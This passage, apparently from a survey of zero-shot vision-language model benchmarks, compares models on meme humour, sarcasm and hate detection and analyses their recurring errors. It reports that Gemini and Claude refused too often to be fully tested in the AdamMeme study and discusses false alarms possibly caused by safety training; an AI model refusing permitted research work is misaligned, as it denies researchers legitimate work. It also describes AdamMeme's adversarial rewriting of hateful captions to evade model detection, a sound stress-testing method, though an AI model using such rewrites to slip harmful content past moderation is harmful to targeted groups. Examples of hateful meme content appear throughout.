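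Llama 3.2 had the same five scores in two quite different set-ups, as would be expected if it always chose the most common label for each task. If so, a program could average 50.9% over the five tasks without looking at the memes. Without examples, GPT-4o mini averaged 51.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49.2%, so the commercial models may have outscored open models that simply repeated a lower-scoring label. However, equal scores do not prove that Llama 3.2 gave the same answers in both set-ups, and the repeated rows could also be a copying error.

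A model that always gives the same answer is easier to spot in a test with only two options. In *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, Basnet, Farabi and colleagues (2025) showed seven open models pictures with captions and asked "Is this sarcastic?" They saw a need for this because earlier broad tests, such as GOAT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark on social abuse in memes, contained little sarcasm.

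They drew 3,000 pairs from MMSD2.0 and 3,000 from SarcNet, a collection in English and Chinese. The last two rows of the table use the class counts for the full datasets:

| Model | MMSD2.0 accuracy | SarcNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (2023) | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 60% | 66% |
| PaliGemma 3B (2024) | 56% | 57% |
| BLIP-2 2.7B (2023) | 53% | 43% |
| OpenFlamingo 3B (2023) | 52% | 43% |
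| Qwen-VL 7B (2023) | 51% | 43% |
| LLaVA 7B (2023) | 46% | 57% |
| Always "no" | 53% | 44% |
| Always "yes" | 47% | 56% |

LLaVA's accuracy on both datasets is within about a point of the accuracy from always answering "yes". BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo are equally close to the accuracy from always answering "no". Only InstructBLIP and Gemma 3 clearly beat the better of these two strategies on both datasets.

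The weak results partly reflect the age and size of these models. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) labelled 78.5% of the MMSD2.0 test set correctly in Chen and colleagues' study. But size and age do not easily explain InstructBLIP's success. In the tests by Gavit and colleagues, an InstructBLIP model had the lowest zero-shot average of the four models. The two teams used InstructBLIP versions built on different language models and asked different questions, so a model's rank in one sarcasm test is a poor predictor of its rank in another.

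### Humour and sarcasm beside other tasks

*MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi et al., 2026) made the broadest comparison. It combined 38 public meme datasets in nine languages, with about 40,000 test memes, and turned most of the tasks into yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 (2025) did best of the six zero-shot models, with an accuracy of 61.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.53. A small text-only model trained on the captions had a higher accuracy (65.0%) but a lower macro-F1 (0.46), probably because it learned to favour the common labels.

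The team also grouped the tasks by subject, though only for one zero-shot model, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025). These are its macro-F1 scores, beside those of the trained text-only model and of Qwen3-VL-8B after training on all the datasets:

| Subject | Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | Trained text-only model | Qwen3-VL-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, including misogyny and stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
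| Misinformation | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Safety, including hate and offence | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Intent, including targets, metaphor and motivation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Humour, sarcasm and vulgarity | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The model's zero-shot scores are lowest on humour and sarcasm. Always choosing the more common label on a yes-or-no task gives a macro-F1 of at least 0.33. An average of 0.30 therefore suggests that the model often favoured the less common label or gave invalid answers.

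In Shahroor and colleagues' results, the trained model did slightly worse on safety and intent than on humour and sarcasm, which contradicts their statement that humour and sarcasm remain the hardest group even after training. Training removes much of the difficulty that a zero-shot model has with humour and sarcasm.

In 2026, Liang and colleagues tested newer open models on existing humour tests, with GPT-4o (2024) for comparison. On HumorDB, which asks whether an image is humorous, the best model was Qwen3.5-27B (2026) with 74.7%, compared with 85.0% for people and 60.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 99% accurate at locating panels in Japanese comics, so its low score on humour is unlikely to come from poor visual perception.

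Dark humour was harder. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025), a version that reasons before it answers, had the best accuracy, 66.4%, on the Reddit memes that Kasu and colleagues labelled. Four of the ten open models scored below 50%.

Gemma 4 31B (2026) scored only 51.1% on HumorDB. It also counted the characters in a comic panel correctly just 13% of the time, compared with 85% for a much smaller model from 2025. Doing badly on both tasks suggests a problem with the set-up or the answer format rather than with humour in particular.

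Newer models may at least raise fewer false alarms. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) reports a text-only test on Romanian news sentences with foreign words mixed in. Gemma 3 27B (2025) called 76% to 98% of the factual sentences satirical, while GPT-5 mini (2025) did so for 26% to 30%. Even newer models did not improve the overall score. On the human-checked sentences, GPT-6 Astra (2026) had a macro-F1 of 58.3, compared with 61.1 for GPT-5 (2025) and 61.8 for the open Gemma 4 31B. News sentences without pictures are very different from memes, so these figures are only weak evidence of how GPT-6 would do on sarcasm in memes.

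### What makes a task hard

Researchers most often attribute the differences between tasks to how explicit the cues are. Gavit and colleagues think the words or picture in a misogynous meme often make the misogyny clear, whereas sarcasm and offence depend on context. Basnet and colleagues likewise argue that detecting sarcasm takes world knowledge and a close reading of how picture and text relate. If this explanation is right, Sakib and colleagues' Bangla memes should be hard to classify, because the team removed about 19,000 memes whose meaning was clear from a literal reading.

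The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Misogyny and motivation, the two tasks that supposedly show the effect of explicit cues, are also tasks where random guessing or a constant answer scores well. The *MemeLens* results don't fully support the explanation either. If obvious wording made the bias tasks easy, a text-only model should do better on them than on the intent tasks, but it scored 0.50 on bias and 0.51 on intent. Zero-shot Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.61 and 0.32. The cues could still be in the images, or the label names could matter, because "misogynous" means much the same in every dataset, while a model has to guess what a particular team meant by "intention".

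Graded scales are another possible cause, since a model can detect the sarcasm and still choose the wrong grade. In one Bangla meme, the joke is that mosquitoes would die if they heard the singer Hero Alam. Its gold labels are "very funny", "very sarcastic" and "very offensive". Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3-VL all answered "funny", "little sarcastic" and "not offensive". The first two answers are each only one grade off, but they count as completely wrong.

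Merging grades such as "little sarcastic" and "very sarcastic" would show how much of the error comes from confusing them. Sakib and colleagues give the confusion matrix needed to do this for their LLM Council, a system in which several models interpret a meme and criticise each other's readings before GPT-5.2 chooses the labels. The system was only 32.3% accurate on sarcasm, mostly because it labelled 76% of the "little sarcastic" memes "very sarcastic".

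Counting both grades as "sarcastic" raises the council's accuracy to about 74.5%. But 74.4% of the memes are sarcastic by that definition, so always answering "sarcastic" would do about as well. The council labelled 94% of the non-sarcastic memes sarcastic, so it hardly separated them from the sarcastic ones.

Weak labels are a third explanation, and they probably matter most for Memotion. If annotators label memes inconsistently, even a model trained on thousands of their labels will do poorly. Gavit and colleagues list the best results they found for trained systems on each task:

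| Task | Labels | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Humour (Memotion) | 4 | 49 |
| Sarcasm (Memotion) | 4 | 33 |
| Offence (Memotion) | 4 | 34 |
| Motivation (Memotion) | 2 | 59 |
| Misogyny (MAMI) | 2 | 87 |

These scores come from different papers and may not all use the same kind of F1. The difference matters for sarcasm, where always choosing the most common label gives a weighted F1 of 34 but a macro-F1 of 17. The trained system may therefore do no better than this baseline, or it may do much better.

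On the two yes-or-no tasks, trained systems reached 87 on misogyny but only 59 on motivation, so the number of grades cannot be the whole reason for the low scores on Memotion. Its crowd workers may not have agreed on what "motivational" meant. Some of its other labels are also puzzling. One meme shows a man refusing to salute at a Nazi rally, with a caption saying that he refuses to stand with the fascists who have taken over Germany. Its gold label is the highest grade of sarcasm, although the caption describes the picture accurately.

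Inconsistent labelling is a less convincing explanation for the Bangla datasets, whose annotators reported good agreement. These are the ranges of Fleiss's kappa for the individual labels:

| Task | Sakib and colleagues | Alam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.66–0.71 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Offence | 0.73–0.81 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Motivation | 0.69–0.72 | 0.86–0.88 |
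| Sentiment | 0.60–0.70 | 0.63–0.75 |

At least some of these figures are wrong. Motivation is a yes-or-no question, so the kappa for "yes" and the kappa for "no" should be identical within each study, but the reported values differ slightly.

Even if the figures are roughly right, annotators can agree on a convention that outsiders would not guess. Two of the cartoon memes that Alam and colleagues use as illustrations joke about killing people, and both are labelled "motivational". A model that has never seen the team's labels is unlikely to predict that. A shared convention would also explain why Qwen3-VL-8B improved so much on humour and sarcasm after Shahroor and colleagues trained it, since random labelling errors would have been much harder to learn.

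The zero-shot prompts gave the models little help with such conventions. Gavit et al. and Sakib et al. listed the permitted labels without defining them, although the Bangla annotators had received written definitions and a practice round of 50 memes. Adding definitions might help, but the LLM Council labelled nearly every meme sarcastic even though its prompts included classification guidelines.

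## Results on hateful memes

In zero-shot tests of hate detection, the better models usually do better than a baseline that gives every meme the same label, but the kind of error they make depends on the dataset. Some models miss most of the hateful memes in one dataset and flag most of the harmless memes as hateful in another.

### Scores on the Hateful Memes test set

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, report the best-documented 2026 results on the Hateful Memes test set, in which 490 of the 1,000 memes are hateful. They also tested the same models on MAMI's misogyny question:

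| Model | Hateful Memes accuracy | Hateful Memes macro-F1 | MAMI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 74.2% | 0.74 | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 70.2% | 0.70 | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 68.6% | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 65.3% | 0.65 | 74.2% |
| Pixtral 12B (2024) | 61.4% | 0.59 | 67.4% |
| Always the commonest label | 51.0% | 0.34 | 50.0% |

GPT-5-mini's exact accuracy on Hateful Memes is 74.15%, which is impossible on 1,000 memes, so the team probably left out a few missing answers.

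These scores are no higher than the 75.5% that GPT-4o (2024) reached in Van and Wu's test, and about ten points below the 84.7% that trained human annotators reached. The models in the table are all small and the two teams used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has stopped.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) tested larger models from 2026 on the 354 test memes of HarMeme, which are labelled for harm rather than hate. Claude Opus 4.6 was 78.8% accurate, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Always answering "harmless" would be about 65% accurate, and the margin of error on so few memes is almost five points, so only Claude was clearly better than that.

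### Missed hate in Arabic memes

Kmainasi and colleagues built AHA-Memes from about 71,000 memes on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, many from pages where they expected to find hate. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B (2025) to label every meme provisionally, then used these labels to choose 5,000 for people to annotate. Of those, 1,850 (37%) were hateful. The team calls this selection representative, but Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled only 0.87% of the remaining memes as hateful. The selection may also make the test easier, since hateful memes that Gemma failed to recognise were less likely to be chosen.

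The annotators were three trained native speakers of Arabic. Their average kappa was 0.91 on whether a meme is hateful, 0.75 on the type of attack, and 0.67 on whether a harmless meme is humour, sarcasm or something else.

The test set has 1,000 memes, 337 of them hateful. Each model received the picture, the caption as text and a definition of hate. The last column follows from the other figures and the class sizes:

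| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.711 | 77.4% | 45.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (2025) | 0.643 | 74.3% | 31.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.628 | 74.1% | 28.2% | 2.6% |
| Fanar-2-Oryx (2026) | 0.535 | 70.0% | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 0.499 | 69.4% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision (2024) | 0.486 | 68.2% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
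| SmolVLM (2024) | 0.473 | 55.9% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) | 0.469 | 67.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 0.458 | 67.6% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Always "not hateful" | 0.399 | 66.3% | 0% | 0% |

The identity of one model is uncertain because it appears as Gemini 3.5 Flash in the results but as Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) in the description of the experiment.

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed more than half of the hateful memes (183 of 337), and GPT-5 missed 242. When these models did call a meme hateful, they were usually right (78% of the time for Gemini and 85% for GPT-5). Recall can be low in English as well as Arabic. The four small models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested found only 34% to 51% of hateful English memes.

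Kmainasi and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Arabic to explain its errors. The model had recognised the pictures and read the dialect correctly, but it mistook implicit attacks on women, religions and sects for humour or satire. The memes it wrongly labelled hateful were mostly crude jokes that the annotators had judged offensive but not hateful. The team doesn't say how many answers it read.

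A second test of the same memes supports this explanation. The team asked the models to choose from ten finer labels, including "mocking", which the prompt listed as a type of hate and defined as ridiculing or belittling a target group. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this label to 465 memes but had called only 197 hateful in the yes-or-no test, so it labelled at least 268 memes as mocking a group in one test and as not hateful in the other. It overused the label, which the annotators chose for only 211 memes. But the inconsistency suggests that it missed many hateful memes because its threshold for calling a meme hateful was too high, not because it failed to notice the ridicule.

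Kmainasi and colleagues also found that all three commercial models made more errors on memes with longer captions. Gemini 3.5 Flash's error rate rose from 26% on captions of 21 to 60 characters to 38% on captions of more than 120. They suggest that longer captions need more interpretation. However, hateful memes in the test set have longer captions on average, so a model that labels nearly every meme "not hateful" will make more errors on longer captions. This could explain most of the rise for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

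### Are the misses really errors?

"Not hateful" may be a reasonable answer for an ambiguous meme even when the gold label is "hateful", but the annotators' high agreement limits how many misses this could explain. When a third of the memes are hateful, a kappa of 0.91 means that two annotators disagree on about 4% of all memes. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of memes with a split vote is 1.5 times as large, or about 6%.

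That comes to about 60 of the 1,000 test memes, assuming agreement on the test set matched the reported average. Even if all 60 had the gold label "hateful" and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed every one, its other 123 misses would be memes that all three annotators called hateful.

The prompt also weakens the objection, because it instructed the models to count an attack as hateful even when it takes the form of a joke or sarcasm. Treating an attack as a joke is therefore no reason to answer "not hateful". Unlike the annotators' guidelines, the prompt's definition of hate also included attacks on political and social groups. This difference should produce more false alarms, not more misses.

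High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, though, because these annotators trained together and may share a questionable convention. One of the paper's examples of hateful mockery is a meme about a girl involved in a viral incident. The meme does not clearly target a protected category, so "not hateful" could be defensible. Such cases may explain some of the misses, but probably not most.

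### Overt and covert harm

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy et al., 2026) measured how much harder it is to detect harm that a joke only implies. Its dataset includes 6,005 memes in English and Arabic, as well as written jokes and videos. Seven annotators labelled every item as safe or harmful, then labelled the harmful ones as overt or covert. Overt harm, such as profanity or graphic imagery, is obvious at once, while recognising covert harm requires working out the joke or knowing the culture. Annotator agreement on the memes (kappa) was 0.84 for safe or harmful and 0.78 for overt or covert.

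The team tested 11 models on the memes without examples. These are the results for the four commercial models and the best open one:

| Model | English accuracy | English covert harm found | English overt harm found | Arabic accuracy | Arabic covert harm found | Arabic overt harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 74.7% | 49.7% | 88.5% | 60.6% | 42.0% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.3% | 45.1% | 80.5% | 61.8% | 42.0% | 46.8% |
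| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 73.2% | 33.7% | 81.2% | 70.2% | 41.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 68.1% | 10.5% | 61.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 72.7% | 36.1% | 70.1% | 52.8% | 33.5% | 31.9% |

In English, every model in the table detected far more of the overt harm than of the covert. In Arabic, the gap was much smaller for most models because they also missed about half or more of the overt harm. Sharshar and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble even reading the Arabic text. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a large gap in Arabic, which fits Kmainasi and colleagues' finding that it reads Arabic well but misjudges what the memes imply.

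The accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between the languages. The English memes are 61.8% safe, while the Arabic ones are 66.5% harmful, so a model that seldom answers "harmful" scores lower on the Arabic set even if it is equally capable in both languages. LLaVA-NeXT (2024) labelled every meme safe and scored 61.8% in English and 33.5% in Arabic. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the 66.5% that a model would score on the Arabic memes by always answering "harmful".

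Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in both languages. Sharshar and colleagues read its answers and found that it often treated harmful jokes as benign.

Their labels are easier to dispute than those in AHA-Memes, because "harmful" here covers much more than hate. The annotation guidelines treat sensitive themes that could cause discomfort, such as sex, disability or religion, as harmful. The prompt for memes lists hate, harassment, sexual content and any intent to demean, among other things. A gentle joke about religion could therefore be labelled harmful even if it doesn't meet the prompt's definition. Sharshar and colleagues give a similar example from their written jokes, a pun about male anatomy with the gold label "harmful". GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo but answered "non-harmful" because the joke demeans nobody. Some of the covert harm counted as missed may reflect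 similar disagreement about what is harmful.

### Rewriting memes to find weak spots

A fixed test set cannot show whether a model understood a hateful meme or only reacted to a crude word in it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdamMeme*, address this by rewriting captions in response to each model's performance. GPT-4o runs the procedure, taking a different role at each step:

1. It sorts memes from three existing datasets, including Hateful Memes and MAMI, by type of harm, and writes down the false belief behind each one.
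2. The model under test explains what is harmful about a meme.
3. GPT-4o writes several explanations of its own, combines them into a reference answer and grades the model's explanation from 1 to 10. A grade below 4 counts as a failure.
4. It rewrites the caption to make the harm harder to recognise, keeping the picture and the false belief. To decide what to change, it looks at the model's grades on similar memes.
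5. The model explains the new version. If its grade falls, the procedure moves to another meme with a similar false belief and rewrites that one too.

In one case where GPT-4o was itself the model under test, it correctly explained a crude meme about sexually abusing a goat, but no longer recognised the allusion after the rewrite removed the explicit word. Testing only the original meme would have missed this failure.

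Adding rewritten memes to the original ones raised the failure rate by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points across 11 models. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.7% to 2.2%, and the rate for ByteDance's Doubao-Lite rose from 23.3% to 28.0%. The higher figures include the original memes, so the failure rate on the rewritten ones alone must be higher.

The procedure also shows where a model is weak. Doubao-Lite's failure rate on memes about race rose from 17% to 27%. Most of the rewritten memes in that category involved racial stereotypes, hostility to Black people or dehumanisation.

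GPT-4o's low failure rate is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers and gave the grades. The team acknowledges this possible bias. People who graded about 600 answers from all the models found failures in 20%, compared with 24% for the automatic grader. The procedure also tests models only on memes that GPT-4o classified as harmful, so it cannot detect a model that labels every meme harmful. If a rewrite accidentally removes the harm along with the crude word, a model that labels the meme harmless is correct. The team did not fully test Gemini or Claude because they refused too often.

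### Misses and false alarms

A model that calls memes hateful more readily finds more of the hate but also flags more harmless memes. Two models can therefore have very different recall because one is more cautious, even if they are equally good at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. A measure called $d'$ (d-prime) separates ability from caution:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

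The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless memes that the model flags, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The measure assumes that a model's internal scores for hateful and harmless memes form two bell curves of equal width. $d'$ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and it is zero for a model that cannot tell hateful memes from harmless ones.

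On AHA-Memes, $d'$ is about 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. These models separate hateful memes from harmless ones almost equally well, although their recall ranges from 10% to 46%. If Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged harmless memes as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would find about 40% of the hateful ones instead of 10%. This estimate is rough because Gemini 3.5 Flash's false-alarm rate is based on only four memes.

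Caution also varies between datasets for the same model. Bhaskar and colleagues made a collection of 5,000 memes, two-thirds of them hateful. They wrote 500 basic memes using 25 techniques, such as coded wording and false praise, and made ten versions of each that differ only in the group mentioned. The reported accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to reconstruct approximately how the models answered:

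| Model | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75% | 80% |
| Pixtral 12B | 97% | 98% |

None of these models could usefully separate the two classes. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 78% of the harmless memes here, compared with only 4% of the harmless Arabic memes.

The likely reason is that hostile language is related to hate in opposite ways in the two collections. In Bhaskar and colleagues' collection, many harmless memes contain hostile words and name a protected group because they are replies to hate speech, while many hateful ones sound polite or compassionate. A model that reacts to hostile wording will flag the replies as hateful. In AHA-Memes, the same model will miss attacks that look like everyday jokes.

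Bhaskar and colleagues see the poor results as proof that models rely on shortcuts specific to the standard datasets. This explanation is plausible for the versions they fine-tuned on those datasets. The zero-shot models had no such training, and their scores could have dropped because the new collection is harder.

The language of the prompt can also change the balance between missed hateful memes and false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini (2024) on the same Arabic memes with an English and an Arabic prompt. With the English prompt, the model missed 14% of the hateful memes and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. With the Arabic prompt, it missed 7% and flagged 57%. The researchers think the Arabic prompt made the model react to individual sensitive words regardless of context.

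The paper's sharpest contrast between languages is less reliable. With English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) missed 50% of the hateful Arabic memes and flagged 4% of the harmless ones, while on German memes it missed 9% and flagged 63%. The paper lists 179 German memes, but the German error rates and F1 score exactly match a test of only 19, with 11 hateful and 8 harmless.

### When hateful memes are rare

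The rarer hateful memes are, the more of a model's flags are false alarms. Suppose 1% of memes are hateful and a model finds 80% of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 memes, 1,000 are hateful, and the model finds 800. It also flags 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless memes, so its precision is

$$\frac{800}{800 + 9{,}900} \approx 0.075$$

or about 7%. If the platform deleted every flagged meme, it would remove 12 harmless memes for each hateful one. To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, the model would have to flag no more than 0.8% of harmless memes.

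The 1% figure is plausible. In Kmainasi and colleagues' collection, the memes that people labelled hateful and those that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled hateful add up to about 3.4% of the total, even though the team searched pages where it expected to find hate.

The imaginary model is also better than any of the models tested on AHA-Memes. Its $d'$ is 2.1, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find 80% of the hateful Arabic memes, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to flag about 29% of the harmless ones. With the error rates they actually had, the commercial models would do as follows if 1% of memes were hateful:

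| Model | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 6.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 28.2% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.4% | 0.6% | 15% |

These estimates may be too pessimistic. The team selected the test memes with the help of a hate detector, so the harmless ones may look more suspicious than ordinary memes, and a model might raise fewer false alarms on a real platform.

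Low precision matters less if people check the flagged memes before removing any. In the imaginary case, moderators would review 10,700 memes instead of 100,000 and still see 800 of the 1,000 hateful ones. The other 200 would stay online unless a user reported them.

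## Errors that recur across the tasks

The wrong labels in these tests come largely from a few recurring errors. Models favour one answer, react to a single sensitive word, treat an attack as a joke, lack background knowledge, take irony literally, or rely on the caption and neglect the picture. The label alone doesn't show which error occurred. For example, a model that answers "not hateful" may have missed the attack, treated it as a joke, or favoured that answer from the start.

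Researchers use two methods to look for the cause of an error. Some read the explanation that a model gives with its label, which is convenient but unreliable because the stated reason may have played no part in the choice. Others change one part of the meme or the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which is better evidence as long as everything else stays the same.

### Covering parts of a meme

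Rizwan and colleagues changed the memes themselves in *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*, the 2025 published version of their study. They tested versions of three open models from 2023 (IDEFICS, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5) on Hateful Memes, MAMI, and two collections labelled for harm, one about COVID-19 and one about American politics. The errors still matter, although the scores are only of historical interest now that much stronger models exist.

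The evaluation used eight prompts. Each gave the model the picture alone, or with a definition of the labels, its caption as text, or both. Each asked for either a label alone or a label and an explanation of up to 30 words.

Some models gave usable answers only with certain prompts. In one reply, IDEFICS labelled a meme both misogynistic and not misogynistic, and defended each label. InstructBLIP described another meme as "not harmful, but it is not harmless". The team ranked a model-prompt combination only if it gave a usable label for at least 90% of the memes. LLaVA-1.5-13B had the highest average macro-F1 with seven of the eight prompts. It did best when the prompt included the definition and the caption and asked only for a label. LLaVA-1.5-7B did best when the prompt included the same information but also asked for an explanation, while IDEFICS did best with the caption and no definition.

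The team then examined 799 memes that LLaVA-1.5-13B had labelled wrongly with its best prompt: 202 from Hateful Memes, 321 from MAMI and 276 from the two harm collections. The procedure was as follows:

1. A program divides the picture into 5 to 12 regions by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. The tester covers one region with a white patch and asks the model for a new label.
3. The tester uncovers that region, covers the next one, and continues until every region has had its turn.
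4. If any patch leads to the correct label, the region underneath it presumably misled the model.

This gives four classes of error:

| Error | Does a patch correct it? | What these memes typically contained |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | People beside apes or goats, swear words, distorted women's faces, words such as "girlfriend" |
| False alarm | No | Content that the team itself considered hateful, misogynistic or harmful |
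| Miss | Yes | Small print, cluttered pictures, nudity |
| Miss | No | Implicit hate, with a caption and picture that are each harmless alone |

The pattern was less clear in the harm collections, where many memes combined several pictures with long captions in small print. To check their sorting, the team used a program to group the errors by the content of picture and caption. The typical words in one group of false alarms from Hateful Memes included "gorilla", and those in one group of misses included "sandwich" and "soap". Other groups only partly matched the four classes.

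The method has weaknesses. The best prompt supplied the caption as text, so covering a word in the picture did not hide it from the model. The model also had 5 to 12 chances to change its label for each meme, and a model that is nearly undecided might change its answer whatever the patch covers. The team tested only memes that the model had got wrong, so the results don't show how often a patch would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

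Rizwan and colleagues conclude that many of the false alarms that no patch corrected are mistakes in the gold labels, and they cite as support that the model kept flagging these memes as hateful. But a model with a fixed bias would also keep flagging them. They also list Hitler and Trump among the common targets in Hateful Memes. Attacking a politician isn't hate under that dataset's definition, which the prompt included, so the model was probably wrong about some of these memes.

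### A leaning towards one label

Some models label every tweet sarcastic or every meme safe, which makes the leaning obvious. A weaker preference is easy to mistake for poor understanding. These are zero-shot results from Chowdhury and colleagues' test on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes, with $d'$, the measure that separates a model's ability from its caution:

| Model | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | $d'$ |
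|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 51% | 23% | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-7B (2023) | 38% | 34% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (2024) | 34% | 14% | 0.7 |

The table leaves out the fourth model, Claude 3 Haiku (2024), because many of its labels were probably missing.

LLaVA could hardly distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones. Qwen2 distinguished them almost as well as GPT-4o mini, but found far fewer of the hateful ones. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute Qwen2's low recall to literal reading, but its higher threshold for flagging memes explains most of the gap in recall between it and GPT-4o mini. If Qwen2 had flagged 23% of the harmless memes, it would have found about 47% of the hateful ones.

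The language of the prompt can create a leaning. Wang, Ren and colleagues gave models the same memes with an English prompt and with a prompt in the memes' own language. These are the macro-F1 scores for the Chinese version of CogVLM2 (2024), beside what the class counts imply for always answering "hateful":

| Memes | English prompt | Prompt in the memes' language | Always "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
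| Arabic | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Italian | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Spanish | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With prompts in the memes' languages, CogVLM2 seems to have called nearly everything hateful. It did much better on the same pictures with English prompts, so trouble following instructions in the memes' languages is a more likely cause than a lack of visual knowledge. The team blames the latter, which they think comes from a gap in the model's training and left it unable to handle memes from other cultures.

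A model's score can also improve because it now favours a different label. InstructBLIP's macro-F1 on the Arabic memes rose from 0.10 with an English prompt to 0.48 with an Arabic one, and the team describes native prompts as a lifeline for this model. But always answering "not hateful" would score about 0.47, so the Arabic prompt may only have switched InstructBLIP from nearly always answering "hateful" to nearly always answering "not hateful".

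This is the only error in this section that appears clearly across humour, sarcasm, offence and hate. It is also the easiest to detect, because a tester only has to count how often the model uses each label.

### Alarm at a sensitive word

LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both labelled a harmless meme in Chowdhury and colleagues' test hateful. The meme contains the word "Jewish". LLaVA-7B's explanation was that the text was derogatory about a person's religion, while Claude 3 Haiku's cited stereotypes and offensive language. Neither explanation identified an actual insult, and the researchers conclude that the word alone caused the label. That is plausible, but they did not retest the meme without the word, so they can't rule out that something else in it caused the error.

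Rizwan and colleagues came closer to such a test by covering parts of memes with patches. Hiding an animal beside a person, or a word such as "girl", sometimes corrected a false alarm, although the caption remained in the prompt.

An Arabic meme in Wang, Ren and colleagues' study shows how a change of wording can produce the error. The meme jokes about a couple's argument, and its caption literally means "You made me hate girls". In colloquial Arabic this is an exaggerated complaint, like telling a partner they have put you off dating. The literal English translation puts "hate" next to a group defined by sex, and the researchers report that it led to a "hateful" label. The picture stayed the same, so the new wording probably caused the label, at least for this meme.

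Both teams suspect that safety training makes models overreact to certain words. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after safety training, which neither team did. All the evidence for this error comes from tests of hate, misogyny and harm. The studies did not check whether models make the same error with humour, such as labelling a meme funny because it contains "lol".

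### Hate taken for a joke

Implicit hate is an attack on a protected group that uses no openly hostile word or image. In Rizwan and colleagues' study, covering a patch of such a meme never corrected LLaVA-1.5's misses. Typical examples paired a cheerful picture of a woman with a caption about a dishwasher or a "sandwich maker". Neither the picture nor the caption contains anything hostile for the model to detect, and covering either one removes half of the evidence for the insult.

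Chowdhury and colleagues describe a meme that mocks a child with cancer. Disease is a protected characteristic in Hateful Memes, and the meme's gold label is "hateful", but all four models classified it as "non-hateful". LLaVA-7B described the meme as a harmless joke about a man's situation, and Claude 3 Haiku described it as a humorous comment on a common social situation. Neither explanation mentions a child or an illness. Qwen2's explanation mentions a child and the child's appearance but still treats the meme as humour.

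These explanations suggest two causes. LLaVA and Claude apparently failed to identify whom the joke was about, so more knowledge might have helped them. Qwen2 interpreted more of the meme correctly but judged it leniently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did with many of Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic memes. A model that identifies the target and still labels the attack a joke may need a clearer definition of hate, or a lower threshold, more than extra facts.

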